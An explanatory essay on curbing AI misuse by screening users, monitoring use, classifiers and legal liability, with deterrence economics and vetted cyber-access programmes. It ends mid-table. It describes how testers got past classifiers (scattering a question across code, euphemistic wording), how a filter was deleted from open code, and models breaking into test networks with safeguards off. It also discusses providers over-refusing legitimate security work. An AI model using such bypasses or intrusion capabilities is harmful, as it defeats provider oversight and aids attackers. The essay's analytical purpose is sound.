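# Screening Users Beforehand or Monitoring Use Afterwards to Prevent AI Misuse

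## What screening, monitoring and liability each do

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for example to write malicious software, run a fraud or design a toxin. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) excludes accidents and incompetence because neither involves intent. Most people who use the strongest models do so through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access through an app or an interface for other companies' software (an API). The provider can screen users by checking who they are and what they want before letting them in. It can also monitor what they do with the model, at the time or later. Or it can leave misuse to the law, which acts mostly after somebody has been harmed, by punishing the culprit or by imposing liability, a legal duty to pay for the damage.

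Suppose a man wants to break into a freight company's network and sell its customer records, and has some technical skill, but not enough to do this alone. He plans to have an AI model find a weak point, write an exploit (code that gets him in through it) and guide him from the first machine he reaches to the ones that hold the data. Quite a few people could intervene between his opening an account and a court hearing the case.

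### Before access

The burglar's first obstacle is the identity check, if there is one. An ordinary account often requires little more than an email address and a payment card. A provider that wants to know more can copy banks, which must identify their clients and understand their business under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. Anderljung and Hazell suggest comparing users with lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and organisations on the US Entity List, an export-control list. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for security professionals who use its Claude models, requires a government photo ID from individuals and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. The burglar has no criminal record and could well pass a check that only confirms his identity. But the provider would then have his real name, which would make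 nearly every later control more effective.

Some providers also restrict certain capabilities to people who apply and are approved. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) splits such a review into a use-case policy, which sets out the purposes that deserve access, and a user policy, which covers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness. To judge purpose, a lab could ask for a statement of intended use, much as many universities require scientists to submit protocols before starting dual-use research. OpenAI's scheme for security work, Daybreak Trusted Access, may ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work they plan to do, and no contract or purchase guarantees approval. Anthropic sorts approved applicants into three tiers. A malicious applicant would have to invent an employer and a job and maintain the story. In *Superintelligence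 Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that difficulty alone to deter some bad actors, and add that a provider can revoke access from anyone who tries to abuse it.

### During and after use

Suppose a malicious user skips the screening application and types his request into an ordinary account. The model may refuse, because providers train models to turn down plainly malicious requests. A classifier, which is an automated filter, also labels the request or the answer as allowed or forbidden, often while the model is still writing.

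*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step system that Anthropic built. The first step checks all traffic using numbers the model has already computed while answering, so it adds almost no computing. Suspicious exchanges go to a classifier that needs more computing and reads the answer together with the question. The first step can tolerate more false alarms because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. In an earlier version, about a tenth of all traffic went on to the second step. Anthropic reports that the finished system adds about 1% to computing.

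Reading both sides of the conversation together matters because testers found ways around an older system that checked questions and answers separately. They scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it, or they had the model write "food flavorings" where it meant chemical reagents. The newer system held up much better. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a trick that drew answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model would give. On real traffic it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, against 0.38% for its predecessor. But Cunningham and colleagues were guarding against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few people have an innocent reason to want detailed instructions on those. More people have an innocent reason to want them on network security, so there is no reason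 to expect so low a figure there.

A classifier can trigger a milder step than blocking. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company adds instructions to the model's prompt to steer its answer when a user seems to want spam or malware.

If an attacker words a request well enough to get an answer, the provider can review the exchange later only if it was logged. Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after answering. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) classes this among "no-visibility uses" and warns that OpenAI may restrict access to its more permissive security models for such uses. Without a log, a provider can judge each exchange only as it happens. This matters because an attack may consist of many small requests, each of which looks like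 routine technical work. Anthropic uses software to summarise individual interactions and then analyse the summaries together, to find accounts whose behaviour looks bad only in aggregate.

The next step is review, in which software or a person looks more closely at whatever the monitoring has flagged. If a reviewer concludes that a user is breaking into a network, the provider can warn him or close his account. A ban is easy to impose but may not hinder the user much, since he can try to open another account under another name. How hard that is depends on the identity check at sign-up. The provider can also go to the police. Anderljung and Hazell, writing about models that design molecules, note that a log of outputs and of who created them could help the police prevent an attack as well as trace the culprit afterwards.

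### After harm

By now the customer records may be for sale, and the state can prosecute. In the United States, unauthorised access to a computer network can bring up to ten years in prison. Prosecution belongs in this last group because it usually starts with a victim, but it can begin before any harm is done. Anderljung and Hazell note that an incompetent assassin can still be charged with attempted murder. Similarly, a burglar whom the provider reports early enough could stand trial while the freight company's records are still safe. The economist Steven Shavell sorted legal controls in a similar way, by whether they apply before a dangerous act, after the act or only once it has done harm.

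The freight company can also sue for damages. It can sue the burglar, if anyone has found him and he has money, or it can try to sue the provider. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, point out that the victim bears the harm first and must then seek compensation through legal processes that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. They also note that liability has some effect before any harm occurs. A provider that expects to pay for break-ins has a reason to prevent them, so it may check people more carefully beforehand.

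### Judging the person and judging the request

Screening and real-time classifiers can both stop the burglar before he gets any help, but they assess different things. In screening, the provider judges a person before seeing what that person will do. A real-time classifier assesses a request and, in its basic form, does so regardless of who sent it.

The difference matters mainly because harmful requests often look like legitimate ones. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the holes, and a tester needs the same help as an attacker and asks for it in much the same words. Knowledge or tools that serve both good and harmful ends are called "dual use", and they are common in computer security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a programmer who wants to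 fix the flaws or from someone who wants to exploit them. OpenAI concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered people working in good faith, and gives this as its reason for adding identity checks.

Anthropic, in its account of the cyber classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5, divides security requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, give attackers far more than they give defenders, and the classifiers should block them all.
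- High-risk dual use covers penetration testing, writing exploits and moving from machine to machine inside a network.
- Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly reachable systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign uses include installing patches and fixing known bugs.

The burglar's request falls under high-risk dual use, and so does the daily work of many security professionals. In Anthropic's words, the two cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The company blocks this category on Fable 5 until it has better controls to limit access to "known good actors". It also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests as a "safety margin", which it made wider than on earlier models. A provider that knows less about its users therefore refuses more legitimate work.

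Suppose that 1,000 people send the burglar's request in a month and that 990 of them have permission to test the network they name. A filter that sees only the words of the request has to treat them all alike. It can refuse everyone, which stops ten crimes and 990 pieces of honest work, or it can help everyone. If the provider instead asks for credentials that 95% of the testers can show and only 10% of the attackers can fake, it turns away nine attackers and about 50 testers. Anderljung and Hazell propose comparing the chance that a measure catches a misuse with the chance that it wrongly catches a legitimate use. That ratio is 1 for the blanket refusal and 18 (90% to 5%) for the credential check. The gain depends entirely on the two pass rates. Stolen accounts and forged papers let more attackers through, and a tedious application form keeps honest testers out.

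*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that systems which consider context usually infer it from the request itself, so a user can mislead them. An attacker can falsely claim to be a penetration tester, or break a harmful question into mundane technical ones that a provider could not refuse without also refusing much ordinary work. Facts verified by a third party, such as the user's employer, are harder to fake. Wybitul therefore proposes that a classifier assign each answer to a risk category, and that the system release the answer only if the user's credentials cover that category. Everyday questions would need no credentials, and the system would refuse clearly harmful ones from anyone. The proposal is only a design, and it leaves open the hard problems of which categories to use and exactly how to verify people.

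Knowing who a user is is not enough either, because people pass a check once and then use the model for months. A vetted tester may become dishonest, or a dishonest person may get hold of his password. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that extra identification and professional information will not prevent all misuse, and the company leaves some safeguards on after approval. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra explains that the company can also make the model more cautious for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so that it refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from them than from other users.

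### The user, the provider, the victim and the state

The burglar's request is criminal because he has no permission. OpenAI includes this in its definition of cyber abuse, which covers dual-use activity with malicious intent, without proper authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. The user and the freight company know whether he has permission, but the provider, which has to decide within seconds, usually does not.

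A user can lie about his name and purpose. If one provider refuses him, he can try another or download an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's servers and so without its logs or bans. The filters that come with such models offer little protection. Anderljung and Hazell recount that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

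The provider can see the conversation, unless it has agreed not to keep any data, and can compare one account with millions of others. It sees less when the user reaches the model through another business. Companies that build on Anthropic's API can choose whether to pass on an identifier for each of their customers, and Anthropic can trace violations more precisely if they do. A provider can refuse a user's requests or slow them down, and it can ban or report the user. It cannot search his flat or see the freight company's network, so it may never learn whether the break-in succeeded.

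The freight company knows whether it hired a tester, and it will probably find out eventually what it lost. It is unlikely to know who attacked it or which AI model helped, and it has no contract with the provider. It can strengthen its own defences, call the police and, if it can identify a defendant, sue.

The state is often the last to learn of misuse, when the victim or the provider reports it, but only the state can use force. It can make the provider hand over records, seize the offender's computer and imprison the offender. It can also change what others must do, for instance by ordering providers to check their users or by moving the cost of a crime onto a company that could have prevented it. American law lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, and Anderljung and Hazell credit the rule with giving financial institutions a reason to invest in security.

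Large providers already combine several of these controls, and hardly anyone proposes relying on one alone. People disagree about where to concentrate the effort and whom the controls should inconvenience. Societies mostly deal with intentional harm by finding and punishing it afterwards, partly because it is easier to see what actually happened by then. But governments restrict some things in advance, such as the ingredients of chemical weapons. AI can help with both kinds of crime, and with many in between. The question for each kind of misuse is therefore whether to rely mostly on controls before access, during and after use, or after harm.

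## The economics of preventing harm and punishing it

Economists studied the choice between preventing harm and punishing it long before it arose for AI, using examples such as polluted reservoirs, hotel fires and stolen cars. Much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) introduced his classification of legal controls by timing, and *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) explained it more fully. Shavell writes about the state, but a provider that sets rules for its users has much the same problem, with account bans in place of fines.

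### When to intervene

The law can prevent a dangerous act, as when a town fences in a reservoir so that nobody pollutes it, or a regulator refuses to let a nuclear plant operate. The law can also punish an act whether or not harm followed, which economists call an act-based sanction. For example, a court can convict a man who shot at someone and missed, and an inspector can fine a hotel for having no sprinklers. A harm-based sanction applies only after harm occurs, and suits for damages are the main example.

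An AI provider's controls mostly fit this scheme. Turning away an applicant is prevention. Banning someone for trying to write ransomware is an act-based sanction, because the ban does not depend on whether the ransomware reached a victim. Monitoring is harder to place, because a provider that cuts the burglar off halfway through the freight company's network both penalises him for what he has done and prevents the rest. Shavell allows for such cases, in which the law responds to one act, such as brandishing a gun, by preventing a later one, such as firing it.

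The best time to step in depends partly on who knows more about the danger. When the state knows little, it has a reason to act late. If it does not know how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire, it cannot set a sensible fine for leaving one around, but it can still make the owner pay for an injury, because the injury is evidence that the wire was dangerous. If it cannot tell which of the people carrying guns will threaten somebody, it may do better to punish those who do than to stop everyone from carrying one. In Shavell's example of the opposite case, the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and the farmer does not. The threat of punishment does little to deter a farmer who sees no danger, so the state may prefer to ban the product, unless it can simply tell him about the risk.

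A user who intends misuse knows far more about the risk than the provider does, which is a reason for the provider to wait and see what the user does. Asking for an employer's name or a statement of purpose gives the provider some of that information earlier.

Punishing people after they cause harm works only if the threat of punishment deters them. Shavell notes that it may not if culprits are hard to find or have too little to lose. A town that would seldom catch polluters is therefore better off fencing off its water. A fence is also cheaper than posting police around the water, but putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be far too expensive. Most dangerous behaviour never hurts anyone, and Shavell guesses that courts would face at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge all of it instead of only the accidents.

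In an earlier paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell asked the narrower question of when the state should make people pay for accidents and when it should regulate their conduct. He said the answer depends on four factors. Two of them, differences in knowledge and administrative costs, are discussed above. The other two are the possibility that the injurer could not pay for all the harm and the chance that nobody would sue him. He concluded that the state should rely mainly on liability for ordinary accidents, but regulate conduct directly when there are serious hazards to health or the environment.

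Scholars often treated an injurer's inability to pay and his chance of escaping suit as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, calling an injurer whom nobody catches a "disappearing defendant" and one who cannot pay "judgment proof." The distinction is useful for AI because an identity check helps find injurers but doesn't make them able to pay. A provider that knows the burglar's name can help the freight company find him, but he may own too little to cover its losses.

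Liability therefore works poorly against deliberate misuse, at least when it falls on the misuser. Misusers hide, and they probably cannot pay for serious damage.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose that someone is considering an act that would bring him a gain *g* and do harm *h* to others. If he goes ahead, he will have to pay a fine *F* with probability *p*, the detection probability. If he weighs risks by their average outcome (economists call such a person risk neutral), he acts whenever *g* is larger than *pF*, the expected fine. On the standard assumption, society wants him to act only when *g* is larger than *h*. The two conditions coincide when *pF* = *h*, so the best fine is

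*F* = *h* / *p*

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the formula for setting a fine, harm divided by the probability of being caught, to Jeremy Bentham, who published it in 1789. In their example, an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in four, so the fine should be $4,000, the total harm done by four offenders.

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that if only the expected fine matters, the state can save money by fining people more and catching fewer of them. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection has the same expected value as a certain $1,000 fine, but needs fewer police. By this argument, the state should set the largest possible fine and a correspondingly low chance of detection.

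But an offender can't pay more than he owns. Once the right fine, *h*/*p*, exceeds his wealth, the largest expected fine the state can threaten is *p* times that wealth, which is less than the harm. For a person with $10,000 who does $1,000 of damage, the formula works as long as the chance of detection is at least 10%. If he does $1 million of damage, it fails even when the police catch every offender. With a 5% chance of detection, the right fine for that damage would be $20 million, and hardly anyone tempted to write ransomware has that much.

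The formula also counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society. That makes sense for a factory that pollutes while making something useful, but few people would count the burglar's profits as a benefit. If the aim is to stop the act altogether, the expected penalty only has to exceed his gain. Suppose he hopes to sell the customer records for $20,000 and has a 10% chance of being caught. The penalty must then be something he would pay more than $200,000 to avoid, however much the freight company stands to lose. For crimes that destroy much more than they earn, this penalty is lower than *h*/*p*. Setting penalties this way doesn't help against someone who would give up everything he owns to poison a city.

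The state can fine offenders and add prison when their money runs out, but an AI provider can do neither. Economists recommend using fines first because a fine only moves money from one person to another, whereas prisons are expensive to run and make inmates miserable.

Mistakes make any of these penalties less of a deterrent. In their dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of* (2008), Polinsky and Shavell consider two kinds of mistake, letting off a guilty person and convicting an innocent one. Wrongful convictions reduce deterrence because people who obey the law also risk punishment, so they gain less by obeying it. In the $4,000 example, if each kind of error happens 10% of the time, offending raises the expected fine by $800 instead of $1,000. A provider that often bans honest security testers by mistake therefore gives everyone less reason to keep to the rules.

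Bans also provide little of what Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a lesser offence instead of a worse one. If kidnapping carried the same sentence as murder, a kidnapper would have no legal reason to spare his victim. Similarly, a user who expects to lose his account for a small offence loses nothing more by committing a large one. Reporting the worst cases to the police restores some of this deterrence.

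### Offenders who cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) considers a man who owns $30,000. He will treat an accident with a liability of $100,000 like one with a liability of $30,000, because either would take everything he has. So he takes too little care, and he may take up a dangerous activity he would have avoided if he had to pay in full. He also has less reason to buy insurance, since 70% of the premium for $100,000 of cover would go towards losses he would never have borne. The model is about accidents, but the same limit on what a person can lose applies to crimes.

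The liability rule makes some difference to how much care people take. Strict liability makes an injurer pay however careful he was, and in Shavell's model people with very few assets then take no care at all. Negligence makes him pay only if he was careless. It works better on people of modest means, because proper care frees them from liability entirely instead of just making an accident less likely. Shavell assumes that care takes effort, not money. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis, strict liability works better when care costs money, which is more likely to be the case for a company.

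A state can also require people to hold a minimum of assets or insurance before they start an activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such rules may exclude people with few assets whose activities do more good than harm.

Punishing an act whether or not it causes harm can deter some people who own too little to be deterred by liability for harm alone. Shavell gives the example of an act that brings a person 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the gain, so the act is socially undesirable. If the person pays only when harm occurs, he faces a 10% chance of losing what he owns, which deters him only if he owns at least 500. If he must pay 100 for the act itself, he is deterred as long as he owns at least 50.

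In the example, the authorities always find him. If they noticed only some acts and traced only some harms, he would need more wealth for either sanction to deter him. If they trace half of all harms, for instance, a harm-based sanction deters only people who own at least 1,000. An act-based sanction also deters some people who own less, provided the authorities notice more than one act in twenty. The less often an act leads to harm, the smaller the share of acts they must notice for the act-based sanction to deter more people.

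One strong economic argument for monitoring is that a provider that keeps logs can detect misuse before any victim feels its effects. It can also penalise users who could never pay damages by closing their accounts, although they may be able to open new ones.

Polinsky and Shavell also note that either a dangerous act or the harm it causes can be easier to detect, depending on the case. An inspector can check an oil tanker's holding tanks more easily than he can find out which ship leaked, but a driver who hits somebody is easier to catch than one who merely speeds. They add that courts can usually measure the harm an act did, while the harm it was likely to do can be hard to work out. AI providers face this difficulty constantly, because the expected harm of a dual-use request depends on who sends it.

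### Whether punishment deters

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews research on crime and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. This evidence does not support Becker's theory, in which a state can halve the chance of detection, double the penalty and get the same deterrence.

Nagin relies on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. One was a randomised trial in which people who owed court-ordered fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time. Another examined California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more in prison for a third serious offence. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one, but the researchers thought such long sentences probably cost far more than preventing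 the crimes was worth.

The remaining three studies found little or no effect on crime. Richmond, Virginia, prosecuted gun crimes in federal court, where sentences were much longer, with no apparent effect on gun homicide. In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned 18 and became liable to adult penalties. Young men in a national survey recognised that the risk of punishment rose when they reached adulthood, putting their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher, but their reported behaviour showed no convincing change.

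Results for policing are more consistent. In Minneapolis, researchers roughly doubled patrols at randomly selected trouble spots, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%. On days of high terrorism alert in Washington, more police were posted around the National Mall and crime there fell. Chalfin and McCrary (2017) review the economics literature in *Criminal Deterrence*. They call the evidence for deterrence as a whole mixed, but find considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

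The US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the Justice Department's research agency, says in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) that harsher punishment does little to deter crime, partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. It adds that short sentences may well deter, but that adding years to long ones achieves little. This is consistent with Polinsky and Shavell's theory, because the first years in prison may be the worst and people care less about the distant future, so doubling a sentence makes it less than twice as frightening.

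Nagin divides the certainty of punishment into the chances that an offender is caught, charged, convicted and then imprisoned. Almost all the evidence concerns the chance of being caught. Nagin also thinks that police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose visible presence stops people from starting, and much less by tracking down culprits later. Studies found that answering emergency calls faster did not lead to more arrests, perhaps because most people call well after the crime, when the offender has gone.

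If this carries over to AI, a provider gains little by threatening ever harsher penalties and more by making detection likely and telling users so. Secret logs can help catch a misuser but cannot deter him. A warning on the screen as he types is more like a patrol car outside a bank, because he sees it before he acts. The study of unpaid fines suggests that the penalty still has to hurt, and losing an account that is easily replaced may not be enough.

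It is uncertain how far this evidence carries over to AI misuse. Most of these studies are about street crime, and someone using a computer in another country has little reason to fear the local police. In one case Nagin describes, the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, and robbery rose sharply while fraud rose much less. Computer crime seems more like fraud. This is a single wartime episode, but it is a reason not to assume that monitoring users will deter misuse as well as police patrols deter robbery.

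### Rules beforehand and liability afterwards

Economists used to treat regulation and liability as alternatives and recommend the cheaper one. Governments mostly use both. An American drug company must test a new medicine before selling it, and patients can sue if it harms them anyway.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, explains why it can make sense to use both regulation and liability. In his model, the regulator knows how dangerous firms are on average but not how dangerous each one is, so it sets a single standard. Used alone, the standard makes the safer firms take too much care and lets the more dangerous ones take too little. Under liability alone, each firm judges its own risk, but a firm that might escape suit or be unable to pay in full takes too little care. When the two are combined, the standard serves as a minimum, and the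 fear of being sued pushes the more dangerous firms above it. The regulator can then set the standard lower than it would without liability.

In the model, the best combination of liability and regulation depends on how much the firm can pay and how likely it is to be sued. If every firm can pay and every victim sues, liability alone is enough. If firms have almost nothing or hardly anyone sues them, liability adds nothing and the state should rely on regulation. The burglar is close to this second case, since suing him is usually pointless, and the state has to rely mainly on prevention. A large AI provider is close to the first. It has money and is easy to find, so the threat of a suit can make it more careful, provided the law holds it responsible for what its users do.

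Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that firms are too poor to pay damages or escape being sued. In their model, a firm does not know how much care a court will later demand. It may take too little care, because a lenient court might not hold it liable, or too much, because each extra precaution also lowers its chance of losing in court. Which effect is larger depends on how uncertain the standard is and how much care costs. Where liability leaves firms too careless, a minimum standard can correct them, and like Shavell they find that this minimum should be lower than it would be without liability. They mention genetic engineering as a technology so new that nobody could say what courts would require, which is largely true of AI safeguards today.

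Checking precautions only after harm occurs also saves money. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives the example of a restaurant where a fire would do $100,000 of harm. A $2,000 sprinkler system cuts the risk of such a fire from 4% to 1%, which reduces the expected harm by $3,000, so the restaurant should have one. Verifying that the sprinklers are there costs $500. A regulator who checks every restaurant spends that amount on each, while a court checks only after a fire, which happens in 1% of restaurants with sprinklers, so it spends an average of $5 per restaurant. The restaurant still installs the system when only a court would check, because without it the expected damages are $4,000. Random inspections cost less than inspecting every restaurant, but still more than checking only after a fire.

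The same arithmetic counts against screening, which requires a check on every applicant, though most would never have hurt anyone. At $5 a person, checking 100,000 people costs $500,000. If one of them is a criminal, the state could spend nearly that much investigating the crime and still spend less than it would on screening. But Shavell's model assumes that the injurer can pay and that a court can establish who caused the harm. He says regulation may be preferable where either assumption fails, and both usually fail when misusers are anonymous.

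Scholars disagree about how far to trust late intervention in general. In *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, Galle (2015) argues that they have favoured it too heavily on the grounds that governments know more after the event. He accepts that late rules use better information, but thinks they can be prohibitively costly, especially when the harm comes from companies whose owners are not personally liable for company debts. Early rules have the disadvantage of treating different people alike, but he uses mathematical simulations to show that even modest information gathered in advance removes much of this disadvantage.

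Logue, one of the scholars Galle criticises, denies in *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* that there is any such consensus. He argues that late intervention is better under some conditions and early intervention under others, and that a mixture is often best. He takes Galle to be making three arguments: injurers may be unable to pay, they may be too short-sighted to respond to a distant penalty, and a regulator can sort people into risk groups beforehand and charge each group a different price. Logue thinks the last two weaken the case for late regulation less than Galle believes, and that the argument about prices may even support a version of late regulation.

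Galle disputes the argument about inability to pay less strongly, and that argument matters most for misuse. His finding about modest information also matters because it suggests that a provider can benefit from screening without investigating its users thoroughly. Knowing that an applicant works for a security firm might be enough to distinguish him from most of the people a provider should worry about.

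### Comparing the costs per user

The costs of screening and monitoring fall on different people and at different rates. A rough calculation, using illustrative figures, shows which quantities matter most.

Suppose that a share *m* of a provider's users are misusers, each of whom would do harm worth *h* if nothing stopped him. Screening costs *c* per person. It wrongly refuses a share *f* of honest users, who lose *b* each, and keeps out a share *s* of the misusers. The total cost per user is

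*c* + (1 − *m*)*fb* + *m*(1 − *s*)*h*

Monitoring costs each user *v* in privacy and storage, a figure that people would put at very different levels, and the provider spends *r* per user on review. The prospect of detection deters a share *d* of the misusers, and the provider stops a share *q* of the others in time. The total cost per user is

*v* + *r* + *m*(1 − *d*)(1 − *q*)*h*

Suppose one user in 100,000 intends to misuse AI. A check costs $5 per user and wrongly refuses 2% of honest users, who lose $200 each, so screening costs about $9 per user, not counting harm from misuse. Nearly half of that is honest users' losses, so a more accurate check could save almost as much as a cheaper one. Screening keeps out 80% of misusers. Monitoring costs $1 per user in privacy and storage and five cents in review. It deters 30% of misusers and stops 40% of the rest, so 42% succeed, compared with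 20% under screening.

Screening costs $7.95 more per user than monitoring and prevents a further 22% of the harm. It becomes cheaper overall once the harm per misuser exceeds about $3.6 million. Most scams cause far less harm than that, but a serious attack on a hospital network could cause more.

The threshold depends heavily on how well monitoring works. Suppose misusers do not fear detection and the provider stops only 10% of them in time, perhaps because they use stolen identities and finish within hours. Screening then becomes cheaper once the harm reaches about $1.1 million. But if monitoring stopped as large a share of misuse as screening, screening would never be worth its higher cost, however great the harm.

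Nobody knows *m*, and the harm needed to justify screening is inversely proportional to it. If one user in a million is a misuser, that threshold is about $36 million. A misuser whom one provider refuses or bans has not really been stopped if they can get the same help from an open-weight model. Where such models are good enough, the true values of *s*, *d* and *q* are lower than they look, and both controls may cost more than they save.

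A provider does not have to choose between them. If it screens everyone and also monitors those it admits, the fixed costs add up to about $10.05. Provided that monitoring works as well on the misusers who got past the check as on any others, only 8.4% of misusers succeed. The costs per user, including the harm that still occurs, are then as follows:

| Harm per misuser | No control | Monitoring only | Screening only | Both |
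|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1.00 | $1.47 | $9.20 | $10.13 |
| $1 million | $10.00 | $5.25 | $11.00 | $10.89 |
| $3 million | $30.00 | $13.65 | $15.00 | $12.57 |
| $10 million | $100.00 | $43.05 | $29.00 | $18.45 |

If the harm is less than about $180,000, it is cheapest to neither screen nor monitor and to leave the harm to the law. Monitoring alone is cheapest for harms between that amount and about $2.7 million, and doing both is cheapest for larger harms. Screening alone is never cheapest, because any harm large enough to justify a $9 check also justifies another $1.05 for monitoring. But if monitoring is so weak that it deters no one and stops only 10% of misusers in time, screening alone is cheapest for harms from about $1.1 million to more than $50 million.

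The assumption that screening and monitoring work independently is doubtful, because screening could make monitoring either less or more effective. People who get past an identity check are probably more skilled than average, and so harder to catch later. But an identity check also makes bans and police reports more effective, which should make monitoring deter more people. The same monitoring can also detect many kinds of misuse, which spreads its cost, much as a police officer at the roadside can notice littering as well as speeding.

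A provider can also monitor everyone and screen only those who ask for something dangerous. In the earlier example, 1,000 people asked for help breaking into a network. Ten were attackers, and the credential check stopped nine of them but also turned away 5% of the honest testers. A refusal costs a professional more than it costs an ordinary user, so this calculation assumes a loss of $2,000 instead of $200. Even then, if the other figures stay the same, screening this group is cheaper than monitoring it when an attacker would do more than about $32,000 of harm. That threshold is about a hundredth of the one for all users, mainly because one in 100 people in this group is an attacker, compared with one in 100,000 among all users.

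## Vetted access for security professionals

AI companies have taken the approach of screening only people who ask for dangerous help furthest in computer security. Anthropic and OpenAI block a good deal of security work for ordinary users. Both run trusted access programmes that lift some of these blocks for professionals who apply and pass a check.

### What an unvetted user could gain

Such a check is justified only if the help it blocks would be very useful to a criminal. The best evidence on this comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. In April, the institute had reported the first model to finish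 an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The burglar in the earlier example hoped to sell the freight company's records for $20,000. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, he would spend less than 1% of that on the break-in, and he would need hardly any skill of his own.

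The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so its results show what the models can do without those safeguards, not what a member of the public can do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test was also easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start.

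The safeguards make an attacker's work harder. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with forbidden security requests disguised by various tricks, the model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got an answer, but breaking into a network takes many steps, so an attacker with an ordinary account would probably be refused repeatedly, and the provider could notice the failed attempts. An approved professional meets far fewer refusals, which makes approval valuable to a criminal.

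### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic started with a much blunter form of screening. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. In a footnote, Anthropic promised a separate "Cyber Verification Program" for security professionals whose work its safeguards would hinder.

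In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic chose organisations mainly by how bad an attack on their software would be, and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

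That criterion would always exclude most defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. A group of 200 covers perhaps one in a thousand of them. Anthropic also conceded that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release such a model to everyone.

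In August, Anthropic tried giving people Claude Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger arises when users can steer a model directly. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, submit their own code and get back a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot ask the model to write an exploit. This serves many companies that would never go through vetting. Attackers could still learn about flaws by submitting code that their target also uses, but they would have to turn those flaws into an attack themselves.

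But people who test networks for a living need the model itself. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its verification programme, which until then had loosened safeguards only on weaker models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models "block most cyber work" and that approved users can now apply for one of three levels of access.

### What each tier requires

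The main rules, as Anthropic sets them out, are these:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
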